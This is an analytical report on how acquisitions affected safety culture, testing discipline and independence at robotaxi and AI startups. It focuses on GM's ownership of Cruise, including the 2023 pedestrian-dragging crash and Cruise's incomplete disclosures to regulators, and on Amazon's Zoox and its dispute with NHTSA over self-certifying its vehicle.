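# What happens to safety practices when safety-focused startups are acquired

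## What an acquisition changes, and which cases are examined

When a company buys a startup that builds self-driving cars or artificial intelligence, it gets the engineers and patents, along with control of the decisions on which safety work depends: how much to spend on testing, when to launch, whom to keep on the safety staff, and whether to honour the founders' public promises. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. General Motors (GM) bought the self-driving startup Cruise in 2016, and Amazon bought Zoox, which makes driverless taxis, in 2020. Later that year Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, in return for shares. More recently, large firms have hired away the leaders and staff of AI startups without buying the startups.

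The parent is the company that owns or controls the other after such a deal. A subsidiary is an acquired company that remains a separate legal entity under its parent.

### Three practices and their visible signs

An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coined the phrase "safety culture" after the Chernobyl accident, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Safety culture*. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* currently defines it in terms of characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues get the attention they warrant "as an overriding priority". The last two words matter most because they rank safety above other aims. When Aurora bought Uber's unit, it said the deal would help it deliver self-driving technology "safely, quickly, and broadly", in a message reproduced by Transport Topics (2020). That message lists three aims without establishing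 which comes first when a deadline forces a choice between them.

It is more useful to define safety culture by what people in an organisation do about risk, including whether they report problems and whether managers act on the reports, than by their attitudes. Outsiders cannot see those attitudes, and staff surveys of safety culture have an uneven record of predicting accidents. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advised looking for places where conduct differs from official statements. A candid incident report is a good sign, especially if it gives a regulator a damaging fact before the regulator asks. The IET describes the opposite case, in which staff know of a hazard but stay silent because raising it "is unlikely to lead to action and may not be welcome". A fall in internal reports could therefore mean that there are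 fewer problems or that fewer people are willing to mention them.

Testing discipline means meeting set tests and thresholds before releasing a system or widening its use, even when this delays the release or expansion. A company shows it by postponing a launch because the system failed a test whose pass mark the company had fixed beforehand. Discipline is eroding when managers change the pass mark after seeing the results. A delay alone proves little, because waiting for a regulator's approval is no evidence of the company's own restraint. Zoox, for example, could not charge passengers until a federal regulator approved its vehicles in July 2026 (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*).

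Independence is the ability of safety staff or reviewers to reach, report and act on findings without permission from people who benefit from a launch. The clearest evidence of it is a reviewer who publishes findings unwelcome to the parent company, or a safety officer who stops a release and still has the job a year later. If the executive in charge of the product must approve a reviewer's draft first, the reviewer is no longer independent, even if the review is good. A company can lose this independence and still test rigorously, but outsiders then have to trust that it does.

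In IAEA (2002), a later report from the same advisory group, the agency's director general Mohamed ElBaradei wrote that engineered safeguards and formal systems are essential, but that it is equally important to win the workforce's commitment to safety through "a genuine corporate commitment". After an acquisition, that corporate commitment has to come from the parent company.

### Who decides what nobody wrote down

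In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) explained why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. They divided rights over a firm's assets into two types. Specific rights are those listed in a contract. Residual rights cover everything else, and some always remain because nobody can foresee and describe every decision that will come up. On this account, owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract has no clause on further runs, so whoever owns the press decides. Hart (2017) calls this right residual control in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture.

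Grossman and Hart's formal model has two dates. At date 0 the managers of two firms sign a contract that settles only who owns what. Each manager *i* then makes an investment *a*ᵢ that no court could verify, such as the effort of setting up a well-functioning firm. At date 1 the production decisions *q*₁ and *q*₂ come due. They were too complex to write into the contract, so the owner of each firm's assets has the right to make them. Manager *i* ends up with a benefit

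*B*ᵢ[*a*ᵢ, φᵢ(*q*₁, *q*₂)],

which depends on that manager's own earlier effort and, through the function φᵢ, on decisions that someone else may control. The managers can still bargain at date 1, and in the model they always reach the outcome that is best for the two of them jointly, given the efforts already made. The damage happens earlier. A manager who expects another person to control *q*, and so to take a share of the gains, puts in less *a*. Hart gives the case of a coal-mine manager who used to own the mine and now works for the power plant that bought it. She needs permission to try out an idea, her new boss can claim part of what the idea earns, and so she has less reason to come up with ideas.

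Applied to safety, *a* is the slow work of building a test programme and getting people to report problems, and *q* is the decision to launch. Suppose a robotaxi startup has an unwritten habit of postponing any expansion while its head of testing has a near miss she cannot explain. The founder has postponed four launches for that reason. A carmaker buys the startup. The purchase agreement covers price, patents and retention bonuses in detail but has no clause on near misses, because nobody thought of the habit as something to sell or protect. The carmaker then tells its shareholders that service in a second city will begin by 31 December. On 10 December the head of testing finds two episodes of hard braking she cannot explain, and she wants four more weeks.

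A year earlier, the head of testing would have had them. Now the parent decides, and it would break no promise by refusing. It may well agree, but she has to request what she used to get routinely, and the answer depends on how much the parent minds missing its date. A refusal would also do a second harm that no document would record. The model predicts that the following year she would look less hard for near misses because she would expect another refusal.

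The founder could have made the habit a specific right by writing it into the agreement, and the parent would then have had to renegotiate before overriding it. The argument would then have shifted to what the agreement left undefined, such as what counts as an explanation. A general promise to leave the startup alone offers less protection than it seems to, even if the buyer is sincere when signing. Grossman and Hart point out that an owner cannot commit to intervene only selectively in a subsidiary, since residual powers are by definition the ones that nobody specified in advance.

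They also say ownership is never absolute. An owner can sign rights away, and a government can take them. A consent order is a settlement with a regulator that binds a company to stated actions for a stated time, so the parent can no longer make some decisions freely.

The model is too optimistic for this subject in one respect, because its bargaining protects only the parent and the subsidiary. Pedestrians and users take no part in it, so the two companies can reach an agreement that is efficient for them but puts other people at risk.

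### How a buyer could make things safer

The theory does not imply that the new owner will be less careful than the startup. Hart's lecture describes work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on private prisons, whose contracts with the government are detailed on food and hygiene but leave large gaps on the quality of guards. A contractor can use its residual control to save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards. A government that owns the prison can forbid this, just as a parent company can forbid a hasty launch. The effect of an acquisition on safety depends largely on which side has more reason to hurry, and a startup with eight months of cash left may have more reason than a carmaker.

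The most obvious thing a buyer brings is money. GM put more than $10 billion into Cruise from 2016 on, according to Claims Journal's *GM Takes Full Control of Cruise in Autonomous Personal Vehicle Shift* (2025). Amazon had owned Zoox for about six years before Zoox set a date for its first paid rides, in August 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026). Few independent startups could wait that long for revenue. But a startup that relies on its parent for all its funding is vulnerable if the parent stops paying, as GM did in December 2024.

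A carmaker also has decades of experience in validating brakes and running recalls, which a young software company has to learn or hire. It has more to lose from legal liability too, because a single bad crash puts its brand, its other products and a lot of money at risk, whereas a startup can lose only its few assets. That should make the parent more careful about launching and can make its testing more disciplined, but its lawyers may also make it less candid with regulators.

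### Four kinds of deal

In a full purchase with absorption, the buyer acquires all the shares and merges the startup's staff into its own teams. The buyer gains residual control, and the startup's reporting lines disappear.

A buyer may instead keep the company as a separately run subsidiary, with its own chief executive and often its own name. The parent has much the same legal power as in an absorption, but it delegates that power and can take it back, as GM did with Cruise. GM owned about 90% of Cruise when it announced that it would stop funding robotaxi development and combine Cruise's engineers with its own (GM, 2024). Cruise lost its separate management but remained a legal entity, which GM (2025) described two months later as a "wholly-owned subsidiary" working on driver assistance for personal vehicles.

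The third kind is the sale of a unit for shares. Aurora bought Uber's self-driving unit for a reported $4 billion, all in equity, and SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that Uber and the unit's other investors would together own 40% of Aurora. That share is consistent with the price, since Aurora was valued at $10 billion after the deal. Uber also invested $400 million in cash in Aurora, for a stake of about 26%, and about 1,200 employees moved to Aurora, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). Uber's chief executive was to join Aurora's board. A seller in this position gives up residual control but keeps a financial interest in how soon the technology earns money.

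In a licence-and-hire deal, a large firm licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders and staff without buying the company. Hart notes in his lecture that buying a coal mine is worth little if its manager is indispensable, because she can still hold out for more pay as an employee. So when most of a startup's value lies in what a few people know, a buyer may prefer to hire them directly. The startup's public commitments remain with the startup, which may no longer employ anyone able to carry them out.

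| Company and acquirer | Date | Price | Kind of deal | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind, Google | January 2014 | Not announced; press reports ranged from $400 million to $650 million | Separately run subsidiary at first | Part of Google DeepMind since a 2023 merger with Google's own AI researchers |
| Cruise, GM | Announced March 2016 | $581 million at closing; just over $1 billion with later payments | Subsidiary, later absorbed | Wholly owned by GM since February 2025; robotaxi work ended |
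| Zoox, Amazon | 2020 | $1.2 billion | Separately run subsidiary | Running robotaxis, with federal approval for paid rides |
| Uber's self-driving unit, Aurora | Announced December 2020 | Reported $4 billion, in shares | Sale of a unit for shares | Absorbed into Aurora |
| Inflection AI, Microsoft | March 2024 | Reported $650 million in fees | Licence-and-hire | Leaders and most staff left for Microsoft; the company went on under new management |

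Primack (2016), in *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation*, attributed the difference between the two prices for Cruise to money in escrow, retention packages and payments still to be earned. GM's finance chief said some awards depended on staff staying or on reaching milestones "from a technology and a commercialization perspective". GM gave no details, so it is unclear from this whether the awards made anyone hurry, but the written terms did reward progress towards a product.

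Two of these companies were still changing in 2026. Zoox opened its first airport service in September (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*). GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, has said that GM's work on self-driving personal cars will converge with robotaxis (Popa, 2026, *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*). In October, GM extended its plans for "eyes-off" driving to pickups and SUVs (Compton, 2026, *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs*).

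### The missing comparison

Five cases are very few, and they differ in technology, decade and regulator. A bigger problem is that nobody can observe the same company without the deal. An independent Cruise might have run out of money in 2019, or it might have launched sooner to impress its next investors. Comparing a company before and after its sale does not solve this, because the company's operations also change. A startup with a handful of test cars becomes an operator with a fleet on public streets some years later, and its incidents would rise with the mileage under any owner. Comparing it with startups that stayed independent is hardly better, because companies often sell when they are short of cash, which can itself weaken testing.

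"Safety-focused" is often the company's own description. When Zoox won its approval in July 2026, its chief executive spoke of "maintaining the highest standards of safety", which is common language for chief executives. If a startup was less careful than it advertised, the new parent may have had little to do with a later failure.

Finally, failures leave better records than successes. After one of Cruise's robotaxis seriously injured a pedestrian, investigators demanded documents and published what they found. When a parent company quietly agrees to its engineers' request for a four-week delay, there is no similar public record, and the engineers may have signed agreements not to discuss their work. The public record therefore probably makes acquisitions look worse for safety than they are, but it is unclear by how much, because the same agreements also hide near misses.

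## How General Motors' targets and oversight affected safety at Cruise

Outsiders can see more of Cruise's safety work than that of any other acquired company in this report, because lawyers, regulators and reporters gained access to its files after a crash in October 2023. The files document the actions of Cruise's managers almost hour by hour but contain very little about GM's managers, so much of any argument that GM's money and targets pushed Cruise to launch too early has to rest on this limited evidence about GM.

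### What GM left to Cruise and what it kept

Cruise had about 40 engineers when GM bought it in 2016. Its staff doubled within a year and numbered almost 4,000 by 2023. Fortune wrote in 2016 that the founders, Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan, had to learn GM's politics "without losing any of the fast-moving startup DNA" that had attracted GM.

Day to day, GM let Cruise's executives handle operations, lawyers, press and regulators by themselves, according to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024), which drew on interviews with 11 former employees and contract workers. But GM executives held four of the seven seats on Cruise's board, and GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired it. GM's head of product safety met Cruise's leaders regularly, and Cruise reported its mileage and every major incident to the board.

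In 2018 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, with $900 million due at closing and the other $1.35 billion once the cars were ready for commercial deployment (Fortune, 2018). This gave Cruise and all its shareholders a large financial incentive to declare the cars ready.

GM sent its president, Dan Ammann, to run Cruise in 2019, and Barra dismissed him by telephone on 16 December 2021. Bloomberg reported that they had disagreed for months. Ammann wanted Cruise to launch its taxi service before working on self-driving Cadillacs and delivery vans, and he wanted to list its shares soon. Barra and GM's board wanted to keep the technology in-house and use it across GM's products. Cruise increasingly needed GM's approval to prepare a service in a second city. It was a separate legal entity with other shareholders, and Ammann's pay package promised him an estimated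 $25.6 million in stock if Cruise was sold or listed. But no contract set a deadline for a listing, so the decision remained GM's.

Ammann's dispute with GM was not about safety. He wanted the taxi launch to come first and was not holding it back. After his dismissal, Vogt took over, having earlier refused the job, and GM's president, Mark Reuss, told Bloomberg Television that the two companies were "totally aligned on accelerating" their joint strategy. Within two months Cruise was offering driverless rides to the public in San Francisco. Ammann had been preparing that launch, so it may well have happened on the same date under him.

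The launch triggered SoftBank's second payment, as Robotics 24/7 reported, but SoftBank never made it. In March 2022 GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and took over the $1.35 billion commitment, according to GM (2022). The purchase raised GM's share of Cruise to about 80%. Hetzner (2022), in *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO*, interpreted it as ending any hope of a public listing or more independence from GM. Cruise lost the prospect of public shareholders, to whom it would have owed its own regular disclosures. SoftBank's exit did not remove a safety check, because SoftBank had been only a non-voting observer on the board.

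Cruise was not publicly listed, so its staff could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. The company started an employee share programme called the Recurring Liquidity Opportunity, which Autonomous Vehicle International described as a way to compete for talent with public and private companies. Staff still held part of their pay in Cruise shares, whose value depended on expected growth. An engineer who argued for a slower rollout was therefore, in a small way, arguing against her own financial interest. By early 2024, GM was offering $11 to $12 for shares that had been worth around $25 a few months before, according to a former employee whom Mathews interviewed.

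### A billion dollars by 2025

In October 2021, GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade (GM 2021). The target for 2025 was $1 billion. A former employee told Mathews that there was also an internal goal of $150 million for 2023.

These figures meant that revenue had to grow almost sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, and then fiftyfold in the next five years, more than doubling every year. A taxi company's revenue depends on how many cars it runs and in how many places, so the revenue targets were in effect a schedule for putting driverless cars on the street. Billy Riggs made a similar point in *On GM & Cruise*, writing that the $50 billion projection probably assumed expansion at full speed, along with a new driverless van, the Origin.

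GM's managers publicly stood by the schedule. GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, said that Cruise had "not backed off the billion dollars in 2025" and that it was time "to start putting up the numbers", according to EV inFocus. Cruise lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, up from $1.36 billion in the same period of 2022 (Hetzner, 2023, *GM boss Mary Barra's high-tech bet unraveling after Kyle Vogt departs*). Losses of about $210 million a month made any delay in growing revenue look expensive.

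In writing, GM asked Cruise to put testing discipline ahead of speed. In its annual report for 2022, GM gave Cruise's goal as delivering self-driving services "as soon as possible", but added that safety would remain "the gating metric" as Cruise expanded, meaning a condition Cruise had to meet before it could go further.

### What staff said about speed and safety

Cruise's former employees disagree about whether the cars were ready. "These vehicles were not ready. And we would say as much," one of them told Mathews. This person thought the company's incident database held too many "unwanted public interactions", such as cars freezing in the middle of a junction. The cars also had trouble detecting objects close to the ground, and staff joked that a car would run over the mayor's cat.

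Another former employee said Cruise tested its cars at length before the 2022 launch, over billions of simulated miles, on private test roads, and for tens of thousands of miles with human drivers. In the early months, this person said, Cruise shrank or stopped the fleet over even small problems.

Both accounts can be true, because they largely concern different times. Several people told Mathews that Vogt began putting scale above all else in 2023. One of them said deployment decisions "were basically being made on the fly at night" by Vogt. If they are right, Cruise had testing discipline while it ran a few cars and lost it as the fleet grew. These recollections are anonymous, and many of the people had since lost their jobs, but other reporting is consistent with them. The Intercept, citing internal documents, reported that the cars had difficulty detecting children, and The New York Times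 reported that remote workers had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to Michigan Public (2023).

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, allowed Cruise to charge for driverless trips in San Francisco around the clock. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, asked Cruise to cut its operations, and the company halved its fleet. With a working gating metric, Cruise would have cut its fleet before a regulator asked.

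### The crash of 2 October 2023

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), by Carnegie Mellon University safety engineer Philip Koopman, reconstructs the crash second by second. It draws on two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

At 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver had just set off side by side from a traffic light in central San Francisco. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the signal, 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The Cruise car's software predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour, while she crossed in front of it. Oncoming traffic made her stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour without braking first,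 and its driver then fled.

One of the Cruise car's cameras recorded that impact 2.9 seconds before the second one. The software had not accounted for a possible collision between the Nissan and the woman, and less than a second later it lost track of her, apart from brief moments. The first impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet in front of it and 0.78 seconds before it hit her. If the car had braked at that instant, it would have avoided her. Instead it sped up slightly, and the software did not command it to brake and steer until a quarter of a second before contact. The car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, and its left front wheel ran over her.

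The software then wrongly recorded a collision from the side because it relied on its tracking from the last moments before impact, when the car's body was hiding much of the woman from its laser sensors. This error caused the dragging. The car was programmed to respond to a side collision by pulling out of traffic and reaching a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then set off again a twentieth of a second later with the woman underneath.

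The Cruise car dragged a woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, while her legs were in view of a side camera. One wheel spun because her body resisted the car's movement. The software misclassified the difference in wheel speeds as a fault and slowed the car to a stop, 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise, the car might have driven on for up to 100 feet. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona had connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then.

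The woman survived severe injuries. Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, which means the car largely behaved as it was designed to. Exponent also conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without looking. Koopman points out that California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and that this car more than doubled its speed. He also argues that it should not have moved after a collision until a person had checked. In a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he adds that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

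Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to clear the lane so quickly because stranded robotaxis had drawn fierce criticism for blocking traffic. If so, that pressure came from the city rather than from GM. He attributes the removal of safety drivers to business and publicity interests, which GM shared. Barra had told Fortune in August 2022, "We're actually charging for rides and there is no driver."

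### What Cruise knew and whom it told

Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, concerns what the company said afterwards. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and Slack messages. It did not interview any regulators or examine the safety of the cars. Several people who had been at the scene or on remote duty had lost their jobs by the time the lawyers tried to reach them, and some declined to talk or never replied.

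Cruise's staff reported the problem on 3 October, but its managers did not act on it that day. At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity, Matt Wood, posted that the car had driven on after it first stopped. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6:00 meeting that more than 100 people joined, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. Just after noon, engineers showed the leadership a chart of the car's movements, and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, said that the data did not justify it. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. By that evening the two had closed the crisis team.

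Cruise's plan for the authorities was to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and then wait for questions.

| Agency | What Cruise did on 3 October | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco mayor's office | Played the full video over a faulty connection; did not mention the dragging | The office asked for nothing more |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | Tried to play the video, which kept failing; did not mention the dragging; sent the file at 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October |
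| California DMV and Highway Patrol | Probably played the full video, again with faults; did not mention the dragging | The DMV denied having seen the dragging and suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October |
| CPUC | Telephoned an analyst; did not mention the dragging; says it offered the video, which the analyst denies | The CPUC ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | Played the full video several times without faults | Officials saw the car move again and asked about it, and Cruise confirmed it |

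The DMV eventually heard of the dragging from another government agency.

NHTSA also requires written reports that describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal drafted the first report, due within a day, and two senior staff approved it, but it did not mention the dragging. The same paralegal filed the ten-day report without supervision, and it also omitted the dragging. After speaking with GM, Cruise's chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, asked to see what the company had filed and told staff to add the missing facts. One of Cruise's lawyers thought this unnecessary because a recall notice would soon cover them. GM again urged Cruise to add them, and the 30-day report of 3 November said that the car had pulled the woman forward.

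Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA that same afternoon and played it to the city agencies, which counts against a plan to hide it from the DMV. It is a much weaker answer to the charge that people at Cruise realised the regulators had missed the dragging and did not point it out. In notes from the meeting to prepare for NHTSA, the deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". Two interviewees gave second-hand accounts of a colleague who left the DMV meeting relieved that nobody had asked about it. After the engineers' noon presentation, nobody at Cruise called either agency back.

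Cruise's senior leaders discussed correcting the company's public statement and decided against it. For much of the day, the communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

The CPUC case ended in a proposed settlement of $112,500, about what Cruise lost every 25 minutes in 2023. The incomplete reports to NHTSA also led to a consent order and to a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back a criminal charge while a company meets set conditions. The loss of the DMV permit, not these agreements, stopped the cars. Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles.

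### Whether GM's ownership caused the failure

Quinn Emanuel represented Cruise and GM jointly. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal messages at length but includes nothing about GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about communications between the two companies. According to a footnote in the report, Cruise "largely operates independently of GM". The main text records that Cruise disclosed the dragging at GM's urging, but it doesn't name anyone at GM or quote the exchange.

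The report hardly looked at GM, partly because the lawyers had to establish what Cruise told officials, and Cruise's staff gave those briefings. Even so, readers can't conclude from the report that GM applied no pressure.

On 6 October, Forbes published a city politician's statement that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. NHTSA opened its investigation ten days later. The record shows GM's urging only from around 1 November, a week after the DMV suspended the permit. On the day of the suspension, Barra had been promoting Cruise's expansion to financial analysts. If Cruise reported major incidents to its board, as Mathews's sources say, GM's executives could have asked about the crash there, and the Forbes article gave them a reason to. A regulator got a more honest report after GM intervened, but GM could have intervened before the ten-day report went out.

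An instance of GM refusing a delay that Cruise's safety staff had asked for would prove that GM's targets caused the haste, but neither Quinn Emanuel nor Mathews describes one. Mathews does cite two people who sensed GM's expectations in the background. One of them recalled a constant feeling that "GM expects us to produce", that the cars had to start running and that Waymo, Google's sister firm, was ahead. This is vague evidence of pressure, and it mixes GM's expectations with the race against Waymo.

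The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023) reported that many insiders blamed a tech-industry culture, led by Vogt, that put speed before safety. It also reported that he wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. The record of 3 October fits this account, since Vogt insisted on approving anything that went to the media and kept the fleet running. He also had a sincere safety argument for hurrying, and talked constantly at staff meetings about the people killed by drunk drivers. Still, a founder who has resigned is a convenient person for both his former colleagues and GM to blame. GM also chose Vogt to lead Cruise, immediately after dismissing a chief executive who would not follow its strategy.

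Cruise would have faced competition from Waymo under any owner. Waymo was in the same race and also belongs to a very large company, yet by Mathews's account it drove 20 million miles with people at the wheel before it sent cars out without drivers. So having a rich parent company does not by itself make a robotaxi company rush. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether GM's particular targets made Cruise rush.

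The software engineer Dan Luu, in notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies and probably more open than at most of them. If Luu is right, an independent Cruise would have treated its regulators much the same way. That would suggest GM exercised too little control over Cruise rather than too much. As a carmaker, GM knew how to report crashes to NHTSA, but it left that job to Cruise, which assigned it to a paralegal.

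Cruise slowed down sharply once GM took charge, but the slowdown is a poor test of these explanations because GM's reasons for caution had changed along with its degree of control. By then, GM's share price had fallen and it had lost the permit.

The tracking errors were engineering mistakes, and people inside Cruise decided to stay quiet, so this evidence does not establish that GM's ownership caused the failure. GM used its control over money, strategy and the choice of chief executive, but left safety and disclosure to managers whom it would judge by how fast Cruise grew. GM's annual report had made safety the condition for moving ahead, but GM let Vogt decide when that condition was met.

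### GM takes charge

Vogt resigned on 19 November 2023 and Kan a day later. GM had already put its general counsel, Craig Glidden, into Cruise's management, and he became one of two co-presidents. In December Cruise dismissed nine more executives (Lynch, 2023, *Cruise jettisons 9 more executives as the fallout widens*), and the next day it announced it would cut 24% of its staff, around 900 people. GM's communications chief began sitting in on some board meetings.

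Early in 2024 Cruise hired Steve Kenner, previously head of automotive safety at Ford, as chief safety officer. Kenner told Mathews that he could veto every step of the return to the streets, even putting cars with human drivers on the road. This made him more independent of the managers who wanted to launch, but not of GM. Reuss, GM's president, had personally interviewed him for the job, and GM's head of product safety joined all his early meetings with NHTSA. Kenner and GM had little to disagree about, since GM was then in favour of going slowly.

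GM also cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion and replaced its stock awards with cash. The switch to cash weakened the link between engineers' pay and the pace of expansion, but it also removed one of the attractions that had drawn startup talent. In May 2024 the three executives then running Cruise said they were in no rush to get back on the road, according to The Star (2024), and the company was preparing to test in Phoenix with people at the wheel. Some former employees who had worried about the old pace told Mathews they were glad.

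Cruise had rebuilt its safety organisation around a relaunch, but GM cancelled the relaunch for financial reasons when it stopped funding the robotaxi business on 10 December 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Barra cited the "considerable time and expense" of scaling up the business and a more competitive market. According to S&P Global, Jacobson said GM had talked to potential investors and found no option that served its shareholders. Neither said the cars were unsafe.

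GM bought out the remaining shareholders and began merging Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance for personal cars. GM had once hoped for $50 billion from Cruise. In January 2025, it expected its hands-free system, Super Cruise, to bring in about $2 billion a year within five years, according to Fortune (2025).

A driver using Super Cruise still has to watch the road and can notice if the car has hit someone. GM's planned "eyes-off" driving would weaken that safeguard, and it would disappear if GM's personal cars eventually double as robotaxis, as its product chief expects. The car's software would then have to determine, in the first second or two after a collision, whether it was safe to move. Cruise's engineers know from painful experience how that decision can go wrong, and they can bring that knowledge to GM's teams. But Kenner's veto covered Cruise's own rollouts,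 so GM would have to grant the same power to someone in its own organisation.

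## How Zoox tests and launches as a separate Amazon subsidiary

Amazon has let Zoox keep its own name, lawyers and car design since buying it in 2020. *感知系统缺陷导致车辆冲进火场* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, repeats a CNBC report that put the price at $1.3 billion rather than $1.2 billion. Amazon had plenty of money but, unlike GM, no long experience of building cars and proving that their brakes work. Zoox had to do that itself, and its disputes with regulators have left a public record of how it did so.

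### What Amazon left with Zoox

Zoox began testing prototypes in 2018 and unveiled its robotaxi in December 2020, so much of the design predates the sale. The robotaxi is electric, drives equally well in either direction, and has no steering wheel or pedals. Its passengers sit face to face. In a letter to NHTSA, Zoox (2022) said it had more than 1,800 employees and that it designs the car, writes its driving software, and owns and operates the fleet.

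Zoox's own general counsel deals with NHTSA, and the Zoox Safety Committee decides on recalls. Zoox filed five recall reports between March 2025 and July 2026. Their chronologies list the committee's meetings and never mention Amazon. Zoox does not name the committee's members there or say whether any of them work for Amazon, whom the head of safety reports to, or who approves opening a new city, all of which an outsider would need to know to judge the committee's independence. Some of the reports mention a "safety clearance process" for new software but don't describe its tests or the results needed to pass. Even if the committee has full power over recalls, it might have none over launch dates, which would matter far more to an owner in a hurry.

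Amazon's role is easier to see in the funding, since it must have covered nearly all of Zoox's costs in the years without fares.

### From employee rides to paying passengers

In November 2022, Zoox was testing its driving software on public roads in California, Nevada and Washington, using converted Toyota Highlanders. Its robotaxi had not yet driven on a public road. By March 2025, a small fleet of robotaxis in California and Nevada had made thousands of trips with employees and guests, according to *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors* (2025), a Washington Post investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

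Next, in June 2025, the Nevada Transportation Authority (2025) temporarily allowed Zoox to carry members of the public around Las Vegas for free, in at most 65 vehicles. By the end of July 2026, Zoox was offering rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco and testing in several other cities, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

Zoox planned to start charging in Las Vegas that August, InsideEVs reported, but it still needed permits from two state agencies in California. TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026) reports that its San Francisco rides were free in September. Zoox also opened an airport service in Las Vegas that month. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reports that in November Zoox began again in Santa Monica with rides for employees, before a public waitlist.

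Four years passed between Zoox declaring its robotaxi legal and the month it planned to charge for rides, and not all of that delay was Zoox's choice.

### The car that Zoox certified itself

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the manufacturer attaches a label stating that the car meets them, and the agency may check afterwards. Several of the standards assume a human driver; the brake standard, for example, requires a pedal. A company whose car cannot meet a standard may ask for an exemption, but NHTSA had never granted one for a self-driving passenger car. Zoox did not ask for an exemption, and on 30 June 2022 it certified the robotaxi as meeting every applicable standard.

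NHTSA demanded an explanation that September. Zoox replied that it had used the agency's published test procedures unchanged for twenty standards and with minor adjustments for four. It said it had devised its own way of applying the controls for three more, and that it had hired several of the outside testing companies NHTSA uses.

Zoox argued that NHTSA should interpret the rules on the missing equipment by their purpose, citing a 1999 precedent. A rule at the time barred engines from starting while the car was in gear. Read literally, it outlawed hybrids that switch off their engines at red lights and restart them automatically. NHTSA decided that the rule covered only starts by the driver, because that was the danger it addressed. By the same reasoning, a rule on mirrors exists so that a driver can see behind the car, and the robotaxi's software detects what is behind it with cameras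 and lasers.

The argument is reasonable for mirrors and wipers. But in the 1999 case, NHTSA supplied the interpretation in a letter about that particular vehicle. Zoox told the agency in advance that it would certify, and offered a visit and briefings, but relied on its own interpretation.

NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023. In 2024, three of its employees visited Zoox in Las Vegas with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. That December, the agency sent Zoox a report listing apparent violations of eight standards. NHTSA did not publish the report, but The Washington Post got a copy from California officials through a public records request.

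Most of the violations were for equipment that only a human driver would use. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, told the Post that they did not necessarily make the car unsafe and did not show how well it drove. But Zoox had not used the required type of glass in the windshield, which could put passengers at risk in a crash. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety called this "a big screwup". Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, said Zoox's strategy was to "get on the road and ask forgiveness later".

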